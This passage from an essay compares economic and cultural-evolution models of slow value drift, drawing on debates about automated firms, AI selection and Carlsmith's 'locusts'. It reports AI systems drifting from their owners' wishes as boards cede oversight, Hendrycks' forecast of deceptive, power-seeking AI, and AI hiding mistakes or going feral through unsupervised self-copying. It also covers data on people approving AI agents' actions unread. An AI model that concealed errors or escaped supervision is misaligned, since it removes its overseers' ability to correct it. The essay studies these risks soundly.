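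However, AI could remove some of the obstacles that have slowed market selection. A developer can copy a management program exactly, whereas tacit knowledge passes poorly from one firm to another. The program also stays when a manager leaves. If automation let a firm double its size relative to its rivals every year, the firm would take over a market in about six years by the calculation above. But if every firm buys the same program, competition between them cannot remove its faults.

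### Would aligned firms abandon their owners?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, asked why any of this would happen if the AI systems were aligned, meaning they tried to do what their owners wanted. An aligned firm would also automate, trade quickly and produce a great deal, but it would do so to pay its shareholders, who could spend the money on food and clean air. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell the board. If oxygen became scarce, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as they do to build factories.

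Christiano also argued that caring about people costs too little to matter in competition. Suppose most investors save 99 per cent of their income and one saves only 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. Even that may be too high. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share is multiplied by

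G^(s/S − 1)

where G is the growth of the economy, s is this investor's rate of saving and S is everyone else's. With Christiano's figures this gives 0.69, a loss of about a third. The argument depends on human needs staying cheap, though. An investor who saved 80 per cent would keep only 17 per cent of the original share, and one who saved half would keep about 1 per cent.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but replied that alignment comes in degrees and that boards could give it up gradually. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells it to hold fewer of them. The chief executive may even warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree to slow down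 together. They all end up with a result they did not want, even though each board got what it asked for given what its rivals were doing.

Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a textbook example of misalignment. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, but he and Critch also disagreed about what to work on. Christiano thought better alignment was the easier way to prevent such a disaster, while Critch thought extra researchers would do more good by working on cooperation between firms and between countries.

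Their estimates also concern different costs. Christiano estimates the cost of providing for people, which becomes a smaller part of the economy as the economy grows, while Critch worries about the cost of waiting for people to decide, which could rise as machines get faster. A firm that loses 1 per cent of its relative size each year by consulting its board keeps about 90 per cent of it after ten years, but a firm that loses 20 per cent a year keeps only about 11 per cent. Christiano's argument that human values cost little therefore does not show that human control would cost little. However, owners would need much less control if they could rely on their AI systems to act well without it.

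Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would stand by. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. These states regulate companies for much weaker reasons than survival. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders, who are few enough to strike a bargain. Critch still saw a chance of 10 per cent or more that, this century, two or more cultures would lose control of AI by competing with each other until humanity died out, compared with a chance of at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system. These are personal estimates that don't come from a model.

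A further comment raised a problem with Christiano's starting point. Firms already aim to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. Someone may own shares in a company that pollutes their town, or in two companies that are trying to ruin each other. A perfectly obedient AI system could therefore raise a firm's share price and still harm its shareholders, though this does not show that firms would abandon their owners altogether.

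### Natural selection or domestication

Critch's story does not require AI systems to be selfish, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would make them selfish. He argues that the conditions for natural selection hold because AI systems differ, developers copy some more than others, and new systems resemble old ones. Evolution, in his view, usually produces selfish creatures. He expects companies and governments competing with their rivals to adopt the most effective systems and give them more and more control, and he expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking.

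In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions for selection do not determine which traits it favours. Dogs meet these conditions too, but breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated too, because people decide which ones to build, sell and copy. They would expect selection to favour selfishness in the way Hendrycks fears only if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they escaped and copied themselves without supervision.

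They also deny that competition necessarily makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and regulators enforce standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lead companies to neglect safety.

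This reply refutes the claim that selection must produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about safety, as Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge. People also breed dogs to attack, and armies may want AI systems that do the same. Engineers understand aircraft far better than the inside of an AI model. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Buyers can see that a plane has crashed, but they may not notice that an AI system hides its mistakes. If such a system also appears to work better, buyers will select for concealment without wanting it, much as the bison managers selected for tameness.

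Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might hide its selfishness to pass its developers' tests. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument is circular. That objection is fair if the deception is planned, but a habit can spread without a plan. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran in 2026, charging agents for every token made wrong answers more common, although no agent was aiming for that.

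The comparison with domestication also depends on who the buyers are. Passengers made airlines safer because they did not want to die. In the production web, automated firms increasingly buy from one another and choose suppliers for speed and price. People might still formally approve every new model, so the models would not have gone feral, but human preferences would have little influence on which ones succeeded.

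## Cultural evolution and economic competition compared as models of slow value drift

In a market, a practice succeeds if the firms that use it make money. In most of the other cases so far, variants spread for different reasons, and different things limited the harm they did.

| Case | What was selected | What counted as success | Who carried it | How fast it changed | What limited the harm | Where intention entered |
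|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food taboos and manioc | Ways to choose and prepare food | Babies and bread that seemed good, respect for the teacher | Mothers, grandmothers, wise women | Unknown, probably generations | Visible illness | People wanted healthy families but took details on trust |
| Clans and peoples | Norms about raiding and helping | Survival, imitators, migrants | Whole groups | 500 to 1,000 years through survival alone | Defeat by rivals | Elders debated some norms |
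| Small families | Preferred number of children | Being copied by pupils and friends | Parents, teachers, friends | One or two centuries | Little, outside closed communities | Couples wanted few children, not a shrinking population |
| Research methods | Quick, careless methods | Publications | Supervisors and students | Decades, or a few years with AI | Peer review and replication, weakly | Scientists tried to be right, and institutions chose what to reward |
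| Go moves and chatbot words | Moves and words from AI | Wins for moves, exposure for words | AI models, then people | Months to years | Lost games, and not wanting to sound like AI | Players studied on purpose, but speakers mostly did not notice |
| Social media feeds | Outraged posts | Predicted engagement | Users | Weeks to years | Mostly the company's choices | Engineers set the formula, and users posted sincerely |
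| Populations of language models | Names, strategies, prompts | Matching, earning or fitting in | AI agents | 10 to 25 rounds in experiments | Experimenters' rules | People wrote the instructions and rewards |
| Chatbot personas | Characters such as Sydney | Users posting and reusing them | Users and chatbots | Weeks to months | Developers' changes, users who lost faith | Users spread them on purpose, sometimes at the chatbot's suggestion |
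| Firms | Business routines | Profit | Firms and managers | Years to many decades | Bankruptcy, customers, regulators | Managers wanted profit but often could not tell what would bring it |

In all nine cases, a variant could spread without being good for people, though sometimes the variants that spread were also good for them. Spread and benefit matched most closely in Go, because players wanted to win and could learn from every game whether their moves worked. They matched less closely where institutions rewarded something easier to measure than what people cared about, such as the number of papers published, or where harm arrived slowly, as it does with badly processed manioc.

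Illness and defeat in war held back some harmful practices whether or not anyone understood why. With feeds, personas and AI agents, limiting harm depends much more on a company or an experimenter deciding to act, and they have less time to decide.

Money directly determined what spread among firms and among the AI agents in the simulated market. It also indirectly influenced some other cases, since platforms earn revenue from engagement and researchers need papers to get jobs. Economic competition could therefore explain more rows of the table than the last one, but it explains very little about the moray eel and "delve" cases.

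### Profit as one reason to copy

The two models are easy to relate formally. Let p be the share of firms that follow a practice. Let s be the advantage the practice gains in each round through profit, either because profitable firms grow or because others copy them for their profits. Let c be the advantage it gains because firms copy it for any other reason, such as its popularity or the fame of the firms that use it. If the effects are small and add up,

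p′ = p + p(1 − p)(s + c)

When c is zero, this formula describes economic competition, a special case of cultural selection in which copying and survival track profit. The two models differ when c is large enough to matter, especially when c and s have opposite signs.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, gives a version in which people copy partly for payoffs and partly out of conformity. Suppose trait x pays less than trait y, and a share p of people hold x. In his model, x still gains ground if

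ασ(p − k) > (1 − α)(b_y − b_x)

where b is the expected payoff of each trait, σ is the strength of conformity, k is the share at which conformity favours neither trait, and α is the weight people give to conformity instead of payoffs. If α is zero, the worse-paying trait always declines. With σ = 1, k = 0.5 and a payoff gap of 0.1, an α of 0.2 lets x spread once more than 90 per cent of people hold it. Doubling α to 0.4 lowers that threshold to 65 per cent.

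An economist could keep the payoff-only model by counting everything that helps a trait spread as part of its payoff, but Bowles points out that this would add nothing to our understanding of how people acquire traits.

### When people's wants change

The formulas so far treat payoffs as fixed, but slow value drift is a change in what people want. Economists long took wants as given. Bowles argues that this was a mistake because markets and other institutions help to form those wants. His term "preferences" includes values and habits as well as tastes. A payment that makes someone recycle has changed their behaviour, but it has changed their preferences only if they also act differently where nobody pays them.

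Bowles lists five ways in which markets can change preferences. They change how choices are framed, alter people's motives through rewards, affect which norms last, give people particular tasks to do, and influence how children learn. The evidence on tasks is perhaps the most persuasive. Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that men in Japan, Poland and the United States who directed their own work also valued independence more in raising their children. Studies that followed people over time found effects in both directions, with jobs shaping people's values and values shaping which jobs they held. In Sweden between 1968 and 1974, workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

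An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to showing a change in values. Groups of five decided how much to give to a common pot. In the ordinary game, each player earned most by giving nothing. In a modified game, a random assignment of payoffs made it best even for a selfish player to give everything. After eight rounds, everyone played the ordinary game. Among groups that could talk before each round, those who had started with the modified game now gave less than those who had played the ordinary one throughout, and they reported thinking less about fairness. Players had not needed to be generous to give under the modified rules. However, a few more rounds in a laboratory cannot show a lasting change in values, and Bowles concedes that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic.

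Parents can resist such changes. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, assume that parents want the best for their children but judge it by their own values, which they call "imperfect empathy". Parents with value A pass it on directly with probability d_A, which rises with the effort they make. If they fail, the child copies a random member of the population. If q is the share of people who hold A, then over time

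change in q = q(1 − q)(d_A − d_B)

Parents in a minority try harder to pass on their values than parents in a majority, whose children will probably pick up their parents' value anyway. In the simplest version, where the disutility of effort is half its square, parents in group A make effort d_A = V_A(1 − q), where q is the group's share of the population and V_A measures how much they mind if their child turns out differently. If both groups mind equally, each ends up with half the population, but a group that minds twice as much as the other ends up with two-thirds.

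Selection by payoff alone, by contrast, leads to uniformity. Suppose V is 0.5 for both groups, and A also has an economic disadvantage that subtracts 0.1 from the bracket. Payoffs alone would eliminate A, but with parents' efforts included, A settles at 40 per cent and would disappear only if the disadvantage reached 0.5. Bisin and Verdier also find that a mixture can survive when one group has more children than the other.

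This model fits well with the persistence of minority religions and ethnic customs, which Bisin and Verdier call pervasive in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*. But parents' efforts do not favour good values in particular. *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2009) found that when many groups compete, only those least tolerant of other groups' traits last. Parents would also have less influence if children learned more from AI systems, as the argument about AI becoming the main host of culture suggests.

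Economics and cultural evolution are closer than the comparison implies. According to Bisin and Verdier (2023), economists have spent two decades modelling how preferences form, inspired by 1980s work in biology and anthropology. The two fields disagree mainly about how much of what spreads can be explained by profit.

### Approving an AI agent's work without reading it

Programmers now give many tasks to AI agents and decide whether to accept the results. In open-source software, contributors submit changes as pull requests, which other people can review before merging them into the shared code. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8 per cent of those made without it. The researchers suggest that AI may have handled easier tasks. Someone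 may also have read the code and approved it without commenting.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of their coding agent's permission requests. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, so they were not approving everything automatically. But when a research firm inserted a dangerous command into a test session, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic published these figures to justify asking users less often, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Even so, people approve some things that they would reject if they read them.

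Now suppose, with invented numbers, that unread approval saves time but lets through enough faults to lower profit slightly, so that s = −0.02. Suppose also that the most admired technology firms do it and others imitate them, giving c = +0.10. If 1 per cent of firms start with the practice, the formula gives these results:

| Effect of profit | Effect of copying admired firms | What happens |
|---|---|---|
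| −0.02 | 0 | Falls to about 0.1% after 115 rounds |
| −0.02 | +0.10 | Reaches 99% after about 115 rounds |
| +0.02 | 0 | Reaches 99% after about 460 rounds |
| +0.02 | +0.10 | Reaches 99% after about 77 rounds |

A model based on profit alone predicts that the practice will decline, while the combined model predicts that nearly every firm will adopt it. If firms compare themselves with others once a month, 115 rounds take just under ten years. Robin Hanson exempts business practices from cultural drift because firms can vary them, but in this example the less profitable practice spreads anyway.

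The prediction depends on admired firms keeping the practice. If they dropped it, imitation would speed its decline. The sign of the profit effect is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight of AI to fall behind their competitors, which would make s positive. Both models would then predict that unread approval spreads, differing only in how fast.

Firms seem to copy practices that bring little profit. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, found that companies associated with popular management techniques, such as quality programmes and teamwork, performed no better than others, though people admired them more and thought them more innovative. Van Bekkum studied guidelines on how many shares executives should hold in their own company. Between 1992 and 2010, these guidelines spread to about two-thirds of the 1,500 companies in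 a major American share index without improving shareholder returns. Connections between boards strongly predicted which firms adopted them.

These findings support a positive c, but the practices they concern made little difference to profit rather than reducing it. Staw and Epstein also found that companies linked to fashionable techniques paid their chief executives more, so an economist could reasonably answer that the techniques made money for the executives, though not for the shareholders.

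A practice can also start out useful and spread too far. *Overshooting of (Useful) Cultural Practices* (Brahm, Loch and Poblete, 2025) calls this overshooting. Approving a trivial change unread is often sensible, but a firm that extends the habit to security code may not notice the mistake for years. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a study finding that agent-written code adds more repetition and more problems to fix later than human code. Those problems appear after other firms have already copied the practice.

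### What each model does better

The strongest point in favour of the economic model is that evidence can clearly prove it wrong. Researchers can measure a firm's costs and profits before asking whether its practices spread. If a costly practice keeps spreading among firms that compete hard, the model has failed, at least for that practice. A cultural model with an unmeasured c can fit almost any result, because any practice that spreads despite losing money has, by definition, some other advantage.

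Adoption curves don't solve this problem, because three of the four cases in the table above would produce an S-shaped curve. The economic model also predicts more clearly what will happen if a tax or price changes, provided people's preferences stay the same over the period.

The main reason to prefer the cultural model for slow value drift is that the way people value outcomes often changes. If the jobs one generation does lead the next to value independence less, a fixed scale of payoffs can't describe the change. The cultural model can represent such changes directly, and it can explain why a practice outlasts the incentives that started it.

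If firms adopt and drop a practice within a few years, I would first try to explain it by profit, and add copying to the explanation only where there is independent evidence for it.

Copying and teaching are a better starting point than profit for explaining values that pass from one generation to the next, though profit is one of several influences.

### Whether competition destroys values or produces them

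Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" examines the worry that values such as kindness will die out if only what is profitable can last. He sets aside the problem of making AI systems do what their owners want, and asks whether good values would still lose to others in the long run.

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. One is the arms race, in which every side ends up worse off than if all had held back. This is hard to fix in practice, but everyone has a reason to want an agreement. The parents in Bisin and Verdier's model have a similar problem, because the two groups' efforts to pass on their values partly cancel out. Both groups could do less and still leave the next generation with the same mixture of values.

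Agreements don't help if some values make their holders more likely to win. Under Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, people with good values can avoid this disadvantage by copying their rivals' strategies and using what they gain differently. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something could not copy that strategy without giving up what they were competing for, and could not bargain with the locust either. More ordinary disadvantages include refusing to lie, stopping to reflect and having vulnerable people to protect.

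The remaining option is to restrict competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locusts. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restriction, but he fears the necessary controls could become tyrannical or stop all progress. One reader thought he had overestimated the danger from locusts. This reader put the chance that defence would be easier than attack in space at about 80 per cent, and so expected unrestricted locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value, though nobody has evidence that could settle the question.

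The optimistic reply is that competition produced human values in the first place. Groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who don't, so selection favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Fierce competition also does not have to make everything alike. Plankton species compete for the same light and nutrients yet remain extremely diverse, partly because when one species becomes very common, others that can exploit its weaknesses gain an advantage.

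This reply works only if the competitors have roughly equal power, so that several can restrain one. They must also gain from dealing with each other, communicate well, and remember who cheated. Cheating must be possible, or norms against it would have no purpose. Calculating the best choice every time must take too much effort, or the competitors would have no use for general rules such as "do not steal".

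AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could have longer memories and communicate faster. They might fail to meet others, because a very capable system could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it, and systems that can merge or read one another's thoughts may not need trust.

Even if every condition held among AI systems, they might still treat people badly. The argument explains why competitors are decent to partners they need and rivals they fear, so it would not apply to people if they had little to offer and posed no threat. Carlsmith notes that cooperation for advantage gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. Competition among Kenyan herders shows the same limit, since under their norms herders are expected to help their own people but are allowed to raid others.

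So competition can produce values that people would recognise, but it gives the least protection to those with the least power. Parents and teachers can keep a value alive even when it puts its holders at a disadvantage, as the calculation with a 40 per cent minority showed. But this works only while the minority keeps enough resources to raise and teach the next generation, and a locust would take those resources.

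### What to change and what to measure

In the economic model, people can stop a harmful practice by making it less profitable. Governments could make firms pay for damage from code that nobody checked, and customers could demand records of who reviewed it. In the example where s is −0.02 and c is +0.10, unread approval would stop spreading if these measures lowered s below −0.10.

The cultural model adds the option of changing whom firms copy and what they see. Admired firms could publish how often they review code and what their failures cost. If publication reduced c below 0.02, the practice of approving code unread would also stop spreading. Publicity would work much less well if that practice raised profits, because every firm that resumed reviewing would fall behind its competitors. Firms would then need a rule that bound their competitors too. The effect on profit should therefore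 be measured before choosing between persuasion and regulation.

Incentives can also affect the values they are meant to support. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experimental studies and found that payments and penalties often weakened people's moral motives, though they could also strengthen them. Engineers who are fined for approving work they haven't read might learn that checking matters, or that it matters only when someone is monitoring them.

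To tell the models apart, researchers would need to follow many firms over several years and record when each one stopped reading its agents' work, how its costs changed, which firms it admired beforehand, and who moved between firms. The economic model is enough if firms mainly imitate profitable adopters and drop the practice when their own costs rise, but not if they follow admired or well-connected firms regardless of cost. It would be especially useful to study an admired firm that had to resume reviews for a reason unrelated to profit, such as a court order. If its imitators also resumed reviews without any change in their own costs, copying would be the most likely explanation.

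Researchers would also have to rule out habit, since people can evidently stop checking an AI agent's actions without copying anyone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

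None of this would show whether values had changed. To test that, researchers could follow engineers who move from a firm where nobody reads agents' work to one that pays them to read it carefully. If the engineers soon check as thoroughly as their new colleagues, and keep doing so after the payments end, their old habit was probably a response to their old employer. If they check only while they are paid to, and no longer see approving work unread as a lapse, the old practice has changed what they think they owe the people who use their code.
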